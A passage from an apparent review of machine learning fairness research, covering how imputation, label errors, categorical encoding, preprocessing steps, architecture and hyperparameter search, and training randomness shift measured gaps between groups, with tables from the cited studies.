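The main limit of Guha's study is that no error-free version of these datasets exists. The publishers removed people's identities before release, so nobody can check a record against bank or medical files. If a gap widens after cleaning, the repair may have introduced new errors, or it may have removed old errors that concealed a real difference. The test labels may also be wrong. The team left them unchanged to keep results comparable, so they scored every model partly against labels that their own software had flagged as possible errors.

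Other researchers avoid the problem by treating published data as correct and then damaging it on purpose. In *Impact of Imputation Strategies on Fairness in Machine Learning*, Caton, Malisetty and Haas (2022) deleted 1%, 5% or 10% of the values in randomly chosen columns of Adult, COMPAS and German Credit. They filled the gaps in nine ways, from simple means to estimates based on other columns, and trained three types of model. They repeated each scenario 100 times, which gave 208,800 results.

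The imputation method and the type of model each had a statistically significant effect on all ten fairness results (five measures for each of two protected attributes). The effect of an imputation method also depended on the model that used it. With so many results, however, significance is weak evidence that an effect is large. Increasing the share of deleted values tenfold made no significant difference to most measures, which suggests that the filled-in values themselves did not change the fairness gaps much.

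Caton and colleagues ranked 33 combinations of imputation method and model by average fairness, with 1 as the best rank. The table shows the ranks for the eight methods that fill numeric columns.

| Model | Best and worst fairness rank across eight imputation methods | Fairness rank with complete data |
|---|---|---|
| Linear support vector machine | 5.9 to 9.2 | 1.4 |
| Logistic regression | 11.0 to 15.3 | 2.3 |
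| Random forest | 15.9 to 18.8 | 2.3 |

The ranges do not overlap, so the choice of model affected the fairness rank more than the choice among these imputation methods. The random forest predicted better than the other two but ranked lower on fairness. Complete data ranked first for every type of model, although several imputation methods came closer to zero on some individual measures, such as the average gap in error rates between men and women.

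Caton and colleagues hope that their random deletions represent a worst case, but that seems unlikely. In the example of the 100 loan records, the distortion is large because all the blanks are in one group. Random deletion spreads the blanks evenly, so it doesn't reproduce the uneven pattern that Guha's team found in most of their comparisons.

### Wrong labels and small groups

Adebayo, Hall and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying and Mitigating the Impact of Label Errors on Model Disparity Metrics*, did the same kind of experiment with labels, switching up to 30% of them at random, either in the test data with a fixed model or in the training data with a fixed test set. They mostly measured calibration error, which is low if, for example, about 70% of the people given a 70% chance of repaying do repay.

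Across the datasets tested, calibration error changed by a larger percentage for the smallest group than for the largest. On one income task, switching 10% of the test labels changed the calibration error by at least 20%, although the model stayed the same. Errors in the training labels also affected small groups more, and even 5% of wrong labels could change their results significantly. The team suggests that a large group still has enough correct labels to reveal the pattern, while a small group may not.

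They also tried three training methods designed to tolerate wrong labels, on a set of images in which 30% belonged to an artificial minority. Calibration for the majority held up until about a quarter of the labels were wrong, but for the minority it was sensitive even at low error rates. Because the errors were random, the experiments isolate the effect of group size and leave out bias in the labels. Real mistakes are rarely this random, and a clerk or a court may mislabel one group more than another.

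Random label errors can change the verdict of an audit even when they are equally common in both groups. Suppose 10% of the invented lender's test labels are wrong. Among group B's apparent repayers there would be about 180 real ones and 10 defaulters, and the measured true positive rate would be

(180 × 0.78 + 10 × 0.20) / 190 ≈ 0.749.

For group A the same calculation gives (1,800 × 0.82 + 50 × 0.30) / 1,850 ≈ 0.806. The measured gap grows from 4.0 to 5.6 points, so a model that passed with a tolerance of 5 points now fails. Group B's rate falls more because the group has a higher share of defaulters, so mislabeled defaulters make up more of its recorded repayers.

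### Turning categories into numbers

After cleaning the data, the developer has to encode the categories as numbers. *Fairness Implications of Encoding Protected Categorical Attributes* (Mougan, Alvarez and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the options with five people from the COMPAS data. One-hot encoding gives each category its own column of zeros and ones. Ordinal encoding numbers the categories, here in order of appearance. Target encoding replaces each category with the average outcome of its members in the training data.

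| Category | People | With outcome 1 | One-hot | Ordinal | Target | Smoothed target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| African-American | 1 | 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.52 |
| Caucasian | 3 | 1 | 0, 1, 0 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| Hispanic | 1 | 0 | 0, 0, 1 | 2 | 0.00 | 0.32 |

Ordinal encoding forces a linear model to place Caucasian people exactly halfway between the other two groups, only because of the order in which the records appeared. One-hot encoding avoids this but needs a column for every category, which becomes unwieldy with hundreds of categories. Target encoding needs only one column and gives the numbers a meaning, but it works poorly for small categories. In the example, the single African-American person gets a 1, which is just that person's own outcome.

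If a category has n members and a true rate of p, the variance of its target encoding is p(1 − p)/n. An unlucky sample can therefore put a whole small group on the wrong side of the decision threshold, with almost no effect on overall accuracy. Smoothing reduces this problem by mixing the category's average with the overall average, giving the category's average a weight of n/(n + m). The last column of the table uses m = 4 and the overall average of 0.4. Adding random noise to the encoded values during training also helps, because it makes the model rely on them less.

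Mougan and colleagues distinguish errors from small samples, which more data would reduce, from differences between groups that would remain even with unlimited data. If two groups really have different rates of an outcome, a model given people's group can predict better and will treat the groups less alike.

In one experiment, logistic regression, a neural network and boosted trees predicted whether the COMPAS risk tool had rated a defendant as medium or high risk. Including ethnicity improved predictions and widened the gaps between groups, in some cases about tenfold. Plain target encoding gave much the same results as one-hot encoding. Moderate noise shrank the gaps to near their lowest level, while overall performance fell only slightly. With the heaviest noise, the results often matched those of a model without ethnicity. Smoothing worked for the regression and the neural network but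 had almost no effect on the trees.

The paper concludes that one-hot encoding consistently discriminates more than target encoding, but target encoding's advantage comes from the noise or smoothing applied to it. The overall figures also don't show that, as the noise increased, predictions became much worse for Asian and Native American defendants, who each make up less than 1% of the data, but only slightly worse for African-American defendants, who make up 44%. The models used default hyperparameters. US credit law would rule out all of these encodings for race.

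The team then combined ethnicity and marital status into a single attribute with 46 values. Even in a model that used neither attribute, the largest gap in true positive rates between the combined groups was 0.16, compared with 0.015 for ethnicity alone and 0.08 for marital status alone. Some of this increase is probably sampling error, because the largest of many gaps between small groups tends to be large by chance.

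### Removing one step at a time

In *Fair Preprocessing*, Biswas and Rajan (2021) measured the effects of individual data preparation steps. They collected 37 pipelines, with 69 such steps in total, from the data science site Kaggle and from earlier research. The pipelines used the German Credit, Adult, Bank and COMPAS datasets and a list of 891 Titanic passengers. For each step, they trained the pipeline with and without it, compared the predictions for the same people, and repeated this ten times. They could not remove an encoder, so they replaced it with one-hot encoding.

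For each group, they counted the people whose decision became favorable because of the step, subtracted those whose decision became unfavorable, and divided by the size of the group. The step's score is the difference between the groups' results, which equals the change in the gap between their selection rates. A score of 0.05 means that the step moved this gap by 5 percentage points in favor of the disadvantaged group. They calculated similar scores for gaps in error rates.

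In one German Credit pipeline, approval rates for women and men differed by only 0.5 percentage points. Without the pipeline's two feature steps, the model favored men by 11.7 points. Biswas and Rajan attribute the change to the step that keeps only the highest-scoring columns. That step reclassified 1.1% of women and 3.6% of men from good to bad credit risks, which accounts for only 2.5 points of the change. The rest probably comes from how the two steps combine or from chance in a small dataset. Like Guha's team, Biswas and Rajan relied on a column that does not reliably identify people's sex.

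In tests of common steps on models for four of the datasets, resampling had the largest effects. It evens out the number of good and bad outcomes by adding artificial records or removing real ones. Developers sometimes use it to make models fairer, but it increased bias on three of the four datasets. Selecting a subset of columns had the next largest effect. Putting numeric columns on a common scale usually changed little.

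Some steps that developers write themselves also had large effects. One Titanic pipeline extracted titles such as "Mr" and "Mrs" from passengers' names, which improved its predictions but created a large gap between men and women. Another numbered 667 surnames in an arbitrary order, which also increased bias. Two Titanic pipelines dropped incomplete records, about a fifth of the data, and showed more bias than two that filled in the missing values. These pipelines also differed in other ways, so they provide weaker evidence about dropping records than Guha's paired comparisons.

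Some of the measured effects are probably noise. On German Credit, seven ways of rescaling numbers, used with boosted trees after a resampling step, gave scores from −0.036 to 0.051, a spread of almost 9 points. A decision tree only uses whether a value is above or below a cutoff. Six of the seven methods, including those with the lowest and highest scores, keep the values in each column in the same order, so they should hardly affect the trees. Most of the spread must have another source, such as the random splits of the 1,000 records.

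Biswas and Rajan also compared effects on fairness with effects on performance. Of 63 steps, 19 changed accuracy and a related score by no more than half a point, and all but two of these barely affected fairness. Steps that brought larger performance gains tended to introduce moderate or high bias. This suggests that swapping steps without affecting accuracy would rarely change the gaps between groups much. Guha, however, found 47 configurations in which filling in missing values had no significant effect on accuracy, and in 19 of them it significantly changed equal opportunity, 17 times for the worse.

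## Architecture and hyperparameters, with face recognition as the main case

After preparing the data, the developer chooses a model and its settings. Caton and colleagues found that the type of model affected fairness more than the method of filling in missing values. For a neural network, the developer also chooses an architecture, which is the number of layers, the operation each one performs and how they connect. Developers usually pick an architecture with a record of high accuracy and add a fairness method if the trained model treats groups unequally. In *Rethinking Bias Mitigation*, Dooley, Dickerson and colleagues (2022) tested whether changing the architecture itself would work better.

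### 355 training runs on two face datasets

A face identification system searches a gallery of photos for the person in a new photo. A neural network turns each photo into a list of numbers, and the system picks the gallery photo whose numbers are closest to those of the new photo. During training, an extra component called the head helps the network give similar numbers to photos of the same person.

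Dooley and colleagues trained 29 architectures on two collections of photos from the web. CelebA has over 200,000 images of 10,177 people, and VGGFace2 has 3.1 million images of 9,131 people. The team used subsets balanced by perceived gender. For each architecture they tried three heads and several combinations of learning rate and optimizer (the algorithm that adjusts the weights). They did 9 to 13 training runs per architecture, 355 in total.

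The system makes an error when the closest photo shows someone else. The rank of a photo is the number of photos of other people that are closer to it than any photo of the same person. If three strangers' photos are closer to a woman's photo than her own other photos are, its rank is 3. A correct match has rank 0. The main fairness measure is

rank disparity = | average rank of men's photos − average rank of women's photos |.

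With averages of 0.6 and 0.3, the disparity is 0.3. A few very bad misses can dominate this measure, because one photo with rank 300 adds as much to an average as 300 photos with rank 1.

Accuracy was only weakly related to disparity. Among models with an error below 30%, the correlation between error and rank disparity was 0.11 on CelebA and 0.29 on VGGFace2, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. The most accurate models had low disparity on VGGFace2 but not on CelebA. The number of adjustable weights in a network did not correlate significantly with any of the fairness measures. The best head and optimizer differed between architectures.

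This experiment does not establish Dooley and colleagues' conclusion that bias is inherent in architectures. The runs varied the training settings as well as the architecture. When the team later retrained the most promising models with three seeds each, the results varied widely for some architectures, including VoVNet, which had been among the best on CelebA in the first comparison.

### Pareto fronts

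With two goals, there is often no single best model. A model dominates another if it is at least as good on both goals and better on one. The Pareto front is the set of models that no other model dominates. Here are five invented models:

| Model | Accuracy | Gap between groups | Dominated by |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 82% | 12 points | none |
| B | 81% | 6 points | none |
| C | 80% | 8 points | B |
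| D | 77% | 3 points | none |
| E | 76% | 5 points | D |

The front consists of A, B and D. Someone who cares only about accuracy and the gap has no reason to choose C or E. Choosing among A, B and D depends on how much accuracy one is willing to give up for a smaller gap. Moving from A to B halves the gap and lowers accuracy by one point, while moving from B to D halves the gap again and lowers accuracy by another four points.

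In the face recognition comparison, the Dual Path Network (DPN) architecture had the lowest error and was on the Pareto front for both datasets, so Dooley and colleagues used it as the starting point for a search.

### Searching for an architecture and its settings together

A DPN repeats a block of three operations many times. The team allowed nine options for each operation, which differ in the size of the image filter and in whether the network rescales its numbers before the filter, after it or not at all. That makes 9 × 9 × 9 = 729 architectures. The search also covered the head, the optimizer and the learning rate, because the best settings depend on the architecture. It works as follows:

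1. A program picks combinations of architecture and settings. After some initial trials, it uses a statistical model of the results so far to predict which untried combinations are promising.
2. It trains these combinations for 25 epochs (passes through the training data) and measures error and rank disparity on validation data.
3. It merges the two measurements into one score and varies their weights during the search, so that it explores different parts of the front.
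4. It drops the worse half of the combinations and trains the rest for twice as long, up to 100 epochs.
5. It adds the results to the statistical model and starts again.

The team ran one search per dataset, then retrained the best models it found with three seeds. The study used 88,493 GPU hours, or about ten years on a single GPU.

They compared the new architectures with standard ones, to which they added three fairness methods. Label flipping randomly changes some training labels of the group with better accuracy. Angular margins make training separate the faces of the disadvantaged group more strictly. SensitiveNets removes information about gender from a trained network's output. Each cell shows the error in percent, then the rank disparity. The first table covers architectures trained on VGGFace2:

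| Fairness method | New (301) | DPN | ReXNet | Swin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.66; 0.23 | 3.56; 0.27 | 4.09; 0.27 | 5.47; 0.38 |
| Label flipping | 4.95; 0.18 | 5.87; 0.32 | 5.73; 0.45 | 5.75; 0.44 |
| Angular margins | 4.14; 0.25 | 6.06; 0.36 | 5.47; 0.26 | 5.23; 0.25 |
| SensitiveNets | 6.20; 0.41 | 4.76; 0.34 | 4.75; 0.25 | 5.03; 0.30 |

The second covers those trained on CelebA:

| Fairness method | New (000) | New (010) | New (680) | ArcFace baseline |
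|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.25; 2.18 | 4.14; 2.27 | 3.22; 1.96 | 11.30; 4.60 |
| Label flipping | 5.20; 0.03 | 12.27; 5.46 | 12.42; 4.50 | 13.56; 2.70 |
| Angular margins | 3.45; 2.28 | 4.50; 2.50 | 3.80; 4.16 | 9.90; 5.60 |
| SensitiveNets | 3.45; 2.18 | 3.99; 2.12 | 3.29; 2.09 | 9.10; 3.00 |

On both datasets, the best new architecture without any fairness method had lower error and lower disparity than every standard architecture with one. On VGGFace2, the fairness methods increased the disparity of standard architectures in five of nine cases.

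The size of the gain is less certain. On VGGFace2, the new architecture had a disparity of 0.23, compared with 0.25 for the best standard architecture with a fairness method and 0.27 for the plain DPN. The paper gives two error rates for that DPN, 3.56% and 3.98%, and the new architecture beats it on both error and disparity only if the higher rate is correct. The gain on CelebA looks much larger, but the second table has only one baseline, and the paper's text gives ArcFace an error of 4.35% instead of 11.30%.

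Adding label flipping to one of the new architectures resulted in a disparity of 0.03. The same method more than doubled the disparity of the other two, although all three are variants of the same design. A developer could not have predicted the method's effect on one variant from its effect on another.

How fair the new VGGFace2 model appears also depends on the fairness measure. Its accuracy differs by 3 percentage points between men and women. With an overall error of 3.66%, that means error rates of about 5.2% for one gender and 2.2% for the other, more than twice as high for the first. The search reduced errors but barely changed this relative difference. On a measure where 0 means equal error rates, the new model scored 0.58 and the three standard architectures scored 0.60 to 0.65.

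### Whether the gains carried over to other face datasets

Dooley and colleagues tested the trained models on six other face datasets without retraining them. The new models were more accurate than the standard ones on all six. On AgeDB, for example, the new VGGFace2 model was right 80% of the time, compared with 72% for the best standard model.

The team had searched for models with small gender gaps, so they also checked for gaps by race and age. On a dataset with race labels, the new models were on the Pareto front for all five fairness measures and dominated the standard models on some measures. The table shows the largest accuracy gap between any two of four age groups in AgeDB.

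| Trained on | Model | Accuracy | Largest gap between age groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGGFace2 | New (301) | 80.0% | 18.8 points |
| VGGFace2 | Three standard models | 59.2% to 71.9% | 21.1 to 28.9 points |
| CelebA | Three new models | 79.9% to 80.4% | 19.6 to 26.5 points |
| CelebA | Two standard models | 65.6% and 68.2% | 27.2 and 31.3 points |

The gains carried over, but gaps of 19 points or more remained. The team reused the trained weights, so these tests do not show whether the architectures would also be fairer if trained on other people's faces.

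### Tuning models for tables of data

Developers who work with tables of records can run a similar search without designing new networks. Cruz, Saleiro and colleagues (2021), in *Promoting Fairness through Hyperparameter Optimization*, did so for a bank that wanted to detect fraudulent account applications. Most of them worked at Feedzai, which builds fraud detection systems. Their dataset has over 500,000 applications, about 1% of them fraudulent. The bank wanted to keep the false positive rate, the share of honest applicants it turns away, below 5%.

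The team measured fairness as the lowest false positive rate of any age group divided by the highest, so 100% means equal rates. The search gave each model the score

α × (share of fraud caught) + (1 − α) × fairness,

where α sets the importance of catching fraud. The search covered five types of model, their hyperparameters and the proportion of fraud cases in the training data. To save computing time, one round of the search starts with 81 random combinations and trains each on 1.2% of the data. It keeps the best third, triples the data and repeats until one combination is left. Calculating fairness adds almost no cost because it uses predictions that the search needs anyway.

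| Search method | Fraud caught | Fairness |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperband, for fraud detection only | 68.4% | 35.2% |
| Fairband, α adjusted during the search | 64.0% | 74.2% |
| FairTPE, α = 0.5 | 59.2% | 80.0% |
| Fairband, α = 0.5 | 52.6% | 81.3% |

These are averages over 15 runs on test data. When the search optimized only for fraud detection, honest applicants in the worst-treated age group were almost three times as likely to be rejected as those in the best-treated group. Fairband with an adjustable α reduced that to about 1.3 times but missed an extra 4.4% of the fraud cases. The bank would have approved 411 more honest older applicants a month. Pushing further for fairness missed more fraud and gained little, as the differences in fairness between the last three rows are not statistically significant.

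*Fair Bayesian Optimization* (Perrone, Donini and colleagues, 2020) considers a developer who already has a limit on the gap, for example 5 points between selection rates. The method starts with five random settings. It then fits two statistical models, one to predict the error of untried settings and one to predict their gap. For each candidate setting, it multiplies the expected improvement in accuracy by the probability that the gap stays within the limit. It trains a model with the candidate that has the highest product, updates both statistical models with the result, and repeats. Finally, it returns the most accurate trained model within the limit.

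In one example of predicting reoffending, changing a random forest's settings reduced the gap from 0.13 to 0.04 and lowered accuracy from 69% to 67%. Perrone and colleagues also compared their method with training methods that build fairness into a linear model. With a limit of 10 points, tuning alone gave lower error than two of these methods on all three datasets, but a third method gave lower error than tuning.

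The settings that most influenced the gap were usually those that control regularization, which keeps a model from fitting the training data too closely. For random forests, the most influential setting was the maximum tree depth. Regularization reduces the weight a model can put on the protected attribute and on columns related to it. In the extreme, all weights shrink to zero and everyone gets the same prediction, which eliminates the gap but makes the model useless. In one run on Adult with a 5-point limit, random search found nothing more accurate than a model that predicts the most common outcome for everyone.

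### Whether any setting matters consistently

If the same few settings always had the largest effect, developers could concentrate on those. In *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026) looked for such settings on seven image datasets. They recommend tuning the optimizer and its learning rate and choosing the initial weights carefully. They report that batch size (how many images the model processes before each adjustment), weight decay and network depth matter less.

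Their detailed results give no general rule for either recommended choice. Starting from weights trained on a large image collection usually improved accuracy but did not consistently narrow the gap between groups. The table shows the mean and standard deviation of the gap over repeated runs for four optimizers. The gap is in accuracy, except for the two skin datasets, where it is in AUC, the probability that the model scores a malignant case above a benign one.

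| Dataset | Groups | SGD | Adam | AdamW | Adagrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Gender | 6.8 ± 0.3 | 7.9 ± 0.3 | 7.7 ± 0.1 | 7.3 ± 0.3 |
| UTKFace | Race | 3.3 ± 0.6 | 2.3 ± 0.6 | 2.7 ± 0.7 | 3.6 ± 0.2 |
| FairFace | Gender | 1.9 ± 0.3 | 0.9 ± 0.5 | 0.6 ± 0.1 | 1.5 ± 0.6 |
| Facet | Gender | 4.3 ± 1.1 | 4.2 ± 0.9 | 6.8 ± 1.1 | 6.0 ± 0.3 |
| HAM10000 (skin) | Age | 4.1 ± 2.1 | 4.5 ± 1.7 | 3.4 ± 1.1 | 5.3 ± 3.2 |
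| Fitz17k (skin) | Skin type | 2.9 ± 1.1 | 2.3 ± 0.4 | 2.1 ± 0.9 | 3.5 ± 1.7 |
| Waterbirds | Background | 3.6 ± 1.8 | 2.9 ± 0.9 | 1.7 ± 0.9 | 1.4 ± 1.5 |

Each of the four optimizers had the smallest gap on at least one dataset and the largest on at least one other. The differences between optimizers were large compared with the variation between runs on CelebA, but could easily be due to chance on HAM10000, where batch size affected the gap slightly more than the optimizer did.

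Model size did not reliably predict the gap either. Tan and colleagues also tested vision-language models from 2024 and 2025, which answer questions about images. LLaVA-1.6's average gap rose from 3.9 points with 7 billion weights to 7.3 with 34 billion. Gemma 3's fell from 10.5 points with 4 billion weights to 2.1 with 12 billion, then rose to 3.2 with 27 billion.

Studies also disagree about how private training affects fairness. To protect the people in the training data, a developer can cap how much each record adjusts the model and add random noise. This usually reduces accuracy, and earlier studies found that it does so more for some groups than others. Records from small groups tend to produce larger adjustments, so the cap affects them more. In 2023, de Oliveira and colleagues suggested that the unequal loss arises mainly because developers reuse hyperparameters from models without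 privacy protection, and that tuning the private model itself can prevent it.

Demelius, Kowald and colleagues (2025), in *Private and Fair Machine Learning*, tested this on tables and images, with up to 384 combinations of settings per dataset. Tuning the private model often gave a better balance of performance and fairness than reusing old settings, but it did not reliably remove the unequal loss. The result also depended on the measure. On Adult, private training widened the accuracy gap between men and women but not the AUC gap. Tuning also adds a privacy risk, because every extra training run on the private data can leak information about it.

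*On the Robustness of Fairness Practices* (Monjezi, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) examines whether advice about fairness still holds when the data change slightly. The researchers first estimate which columns in a dataset influence which others. The data often don't settle the direction of influence, so for the Adult dataset, for example, they fit one causal model in which gender influences occupation and another in which occupation influences gender. They then generate an artificial dataset from each causal model, train machine learning models on both datasets, and compare the effects of a given fairness practice.

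In one demonstration with logistic regression, dropping some columns, such as working hours and marital status, widened the gap in true positive rates by up to 15 points in one version of the dataset. In the other version, every tested choice of columns to drop narrowed the gap. The effect of hyperparameters on group fairness was more consistent, at least for logistic regression, where it was robust to small changes in the causal structure. This result concerns changes to a dataset's structure, so it does not conflict with Tan's finding that the best optimizer for image models differs between quite different datasets.

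### Gaps that grow again on new data

A search for the smallest gap favors models whose gaps on the validation data are small partly by chance. Suppose 100 equally accurate models all have a true gap of 6 points, and sampling error moves each measured gap by about 2 points, independently of the others. The smallest of the 100 measured gaps will be about 1 point on average, but the selected model's expected gap on new data is still 6 points. In practice, models tested on the same people share part of the sampling error, which makes the effect smaller.

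An earlier paper on Fairband, *A Bandit-Based Algorithm for Fairness-Aware Hyperparameter Optimization* (Cruz, Saleiro and colleagues, 2020), reports fairness on both validation and test data. It measures fairness with ratios of group rates, so higher values are fairer.

| Dataset | Search for performance only: validation → test | Search that includes fairness: validation → test |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 17.7% → 24.1% | 97.0% → 41.6% |
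| Donors Choose (school funding) | 28.8% → 34.7% | 97.9% → 87.3% |
| Adult | 53.2% → 53.3% | 95.6% → 93.9% |
| Bank account fraud | 40.7% → 43.9% | 69.7% → 74.9% |

Fairness fell on test data for three of the four datasets when the search had selected for it, and for none when the search had ignored it. The drop was by far the biggest on COMPAS, the smallest dataset, and there was no drop on the bank data, the largest. Even on COMPAS, the model from the fairness search was fairer on test data than the model from the search that ignored fairness.

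Cruz and colleagues attribute the COMPAS result to the small dataset and a strict threshold, which allowed only 2% false positives. If the validation data included 300 people who did not reoffend in each of two groups, a 2% rate would mean six false positives per group, and a model with exactly six in each would score 100%. If the same model produced four in one group and eight in the other on new data, its score would drop to 50%.

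Tan and colleagues found the same problem with fairness methods. They checked whether each method made an image model more accurate for both groups than a well-tuned ordinary model. Retraining only the last layer of the network did so on the validation data of all seven datasets, but on the test data of only two. Randomly altering the training images, for example by rotating them, did so on both the validation and test data of all seven.

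Perrone and colleagues report results on the same validation data that guided the search, so the results may be too optimistic. The German Credit validation set has only 300 people, so sampling error alone could move the gap by about 5 points, which is the limit the search had to meet. A developer who relies on such a search needs a separate test set large enough to measure the gap.

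## Training the same model again

Researchers measure how much a fairness result depends on a particular training run by keeping the pipeline fixed and training the model again. In Dooley's study, some face recognition models gave widely different results with a new seed.

### Sixteen runs with one seed

The strictest version of this test keeps even the seed the same. In *Are My Deep Learning Systems Fair?*, Qian, Pham and colleagues (2021) ran each training procedure 16 times with identical data, code, hardware and seed. Every run started from the same weights and went through the images in the same order. The team tested 27 image classification techniques (22 fairness methods and five baselines), training 432 models in total.

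The models still differed because computers store numbers with limited precision, so the result of a sum depends on the order in which they add its terms. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100, it gets 100.4, which rounds to 100. Adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which rounds to 101. A graphics processor (GPU) splits long sums among many parallel threads, and the order in which it combines their results can change from run to run. The rounding differences slightly alter the weights, which affects every later step. Summers and Dinneen found in 2021 that changing a single bit in the starting weights makes the predictions of two networks diverge as much as changing the seed does. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, replicated this, although the result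 depended on the length of training.

The widest range came from a fairness method trained on the CelebA photos. Its demographic parity difference was 27.3% in the fairest run and 39.9% in the least fair. Qian and colleagues measured disparate impact on a scale where 0% means equal selection rates and 20% corresponds to the four-fifths test, a legal threshold. A different model scored 17.9% in one run and 20.4% in another, on either side of that threshold.

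Such variation can change which of two methods looks better. Gradient reversal trains a network to keep the protected attribute out of its internal representation of an image. The table compares it with the baseline on bias amplification, which is how much a model exaggerates a link between group and label.

| | One run of each | Average of 16 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 7.8% | 7.4% |
| Gradient reversal | 6.1% | 8.7% |

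Gradient reversal increased bias on average (p = 0.0011), but a researcher who saw only the first column would conclude that it reduces bias. In 14 of 154 comparisons, a fairness method was worse than its baseline on average but had at least one run that looked better. The team also surveyed 32 papers on fairness in deep learning from 2016 to 2020 and found that only 11 (34.4%) used several identical runs.

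These figures are the extremes of a large study. For a baseline that labels everyday photos, the demographic parity difference moved by less than 0.1 points across 16 runs. But that is an average over many labels. For one label, disparate impact differed by 100 points between runs, from completely fair to completely unfair. The label was probably rare, so a few changed predictions were enough to cause this swing.

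Deterministic modes in the software available in 2021 did not remove the variation. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) still describes exact repeatability on GPUs as often impractical and advises researchers to plan for variation across seeds. Exact repeatability would help with debugging, but it would only reproduce the same arbitrary model each time.

### Equal test scores, different behavior

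Most studies let the random seed vary. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a pipeline underspecified if it can return many models that perform about equally well on held-out data from the training population. Those models form something close to a Rashomon set, and nothing in the pipeline selects for the ones that treat groups alike.

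One of the Google team's examples is a model that classifies skin conditions from photos. The team took a network already trained on general images and fine-tuned it, or trained it further, on the new task. They did this ten times, changing only the random starting weights for fine-tuning, and compared the models' accuracy across skin types on the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from I (palest) to VI (darkest). Accuracy varied more from model to model for types II and IV than it did overall.

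Accuracy varies more by chance in small groups, so the team ran a permutation test. They shuffled the skin types among the test cases many times and measured how much the ten accuracies varied within each random group. The p-value is the share of shuffles in which the accuracies varied at least as much as they did in the real group.

| Skin type | Test cases | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| II | 437 | 0.29 |
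| III | 2,619 | 0.54 |
| IV | 798 | 0.03 |
| V | 109 | 0.42 |

Only type IV stands out, but four independent tests would produce at least one p-value of 0.03 or lower by chance about 11% of the time. D'Amour and colleagues call the result exploratory, and on its own it is weak evidence that the seed matters more for some skin types than for others.

Their evidence from language models is stronger. They trained BERT, a language model from 2018, with five random seeds and fine-tuned each of the five models 20 times to work out whom a pronoun refers to. All 100 models were between 96.0% and 96.5% accurate. They then measured how strongly each model linked professions to a gender, and correlated that with the actual share of women in each profession. The correlations ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. Earlier researchers had found 0.31 to 0.55 across different types of model, so changing the seed mattered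 about as much as changing the type. A model's accuracy was almost unrelated to the strength of its stereotypes. Models that shared their initial training (pretraining) tended to resemble each other, so part of the difference arose before fine-tuning.

Few research groups can afford to pretrain a language model many times, so Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (*The MultiBERTs*, 2021) released 25 versions of a smaller BERT that differ in initial weights and data order. Each took about 1,700 processor-hours to train. On a similar test of gender and professions, two of the 25 differed by 0.20 in the correlation (p = 0.009). A researcher who studies only one of the models may wrongly attribute its behavior to the training procedure.

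### Separating data order from initial weights

A seed usually controls several things. Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, separated two of them, the initial weights and the order of the training records. They trained networks with one hidden layer of 64 units to predict income and employment from the Folktables data and smiles in CelebA photos. Each network trained for 300 epochs on the same training records, reshuffled every epoch. They measured fairness by average odds, the mean of the gaps between men and women in true positive rate and in false positive rate.

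They trained 50 networks with random initial weights and a random data order, 50 with only the data order fixed, and 50 with only the initial weights fixed. The final gap varied about as much with fixed initial weights as with both random, and far less with a fixed data order. They also measured the gap after every epoch from 100 to 300 and calculated how closely these measurements matched between runs.

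| Task | Correlation with the same data order | Correlation with the same initial weights |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.94 | 0.04 |
| Employment | 0.89 | 0.01 |
| Smiling | 0.92 | 0.01 |

Networks that saw the data in the same order had fairness gaps that rose and fell together, even though they started from different weights. The gaps showed no common pattern when networks had the same starting weights but saw the data in different orders.

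The records a network sees last in training affect its fairness gap the most. Ganesh and colleagues trained 1,000 saved networks, taken from different runs and epochs, for one more epoch with the data in the same order. The networks' fairness gaps moved close to a single value, regardless of their earlier training.

The effect is strong enough to exploit. The team put records of equal numbers of high- and low-income women at the end of an epoch, which reduced the gap about as much as established fairness methods do. When it instead used one high-income woman for every three low-income women, the gap became much larger than the baseline's, without much loss in overall performance. The training set contained the same people in both cases, so an auditor who checked only its contents would miss the manipulation.

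Much of this sensitivity comes from under-represented groups. Between epochs 100 and 300, overall performance was stable, but predictions for individuals kept changing. High-income women were the smallest of the four combinations of gender and income, and their predictions were almost twice as likely to change at least once as those of any other combination. The true positive rate for women depends entirely on this group, so the gap in true positive rates between women and men is unstable even when accuracy is stable. The gap still fluctuated when one network was trained for 3,000 epochs.

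It is less clear whether data order matters most in larger networks. According to Jordan's review, two earlier studies of changes in individual predictions found that initial weights mattered more, while another study found that data order did. Summers and Dinneen's one-bit experiment suggests that any small disturbance can have the full effect. D'Amour's BERT models also kept a trace of their pretraining seed after fine-tuning, which would be surprising if only the latest records mattered.

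### One long run as a substitute for many

If the latest data order determines the gap, each epoch of a long run samples the gap much as a new run would. Ganesh and colleagues therefore propose measuring the gap at many epochs of one run and using its variation to estimate the variation between runs. Training once and measuring the gap at 50 epochs takes about one-fiftieth of the computing time of training 50 times.

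The gaps from 200 runs had a similar distribution to those from epochs 100 to 300 of one run. The share of gaps below any given value differed by at most 0.07 between the two sets, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.71). With about 200 values in each set, only a difference of about 0.14 or more would be significant, so the two distributions may not be the same.

The shortcut works only if the model keeps training long after its accuracy has leveled off. Developers often fine-tune language models for only a few epochs (Sellam's team used two or three), which leaves almost no later epochs to measure. Many training schedules also shrink the learning rate towards zero, so the last epochs barely change the model and the gap would look more stable than it is. The shortcut also misses differences between runs that last from start to finish. For example, all 20 fine-tuned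 versions of one BERT model could share a strong gender stereotype, and measuring every epoch of all 20 would not reveal that another pretraining seed gives a weaker one.

### Whether the variation matters on new data

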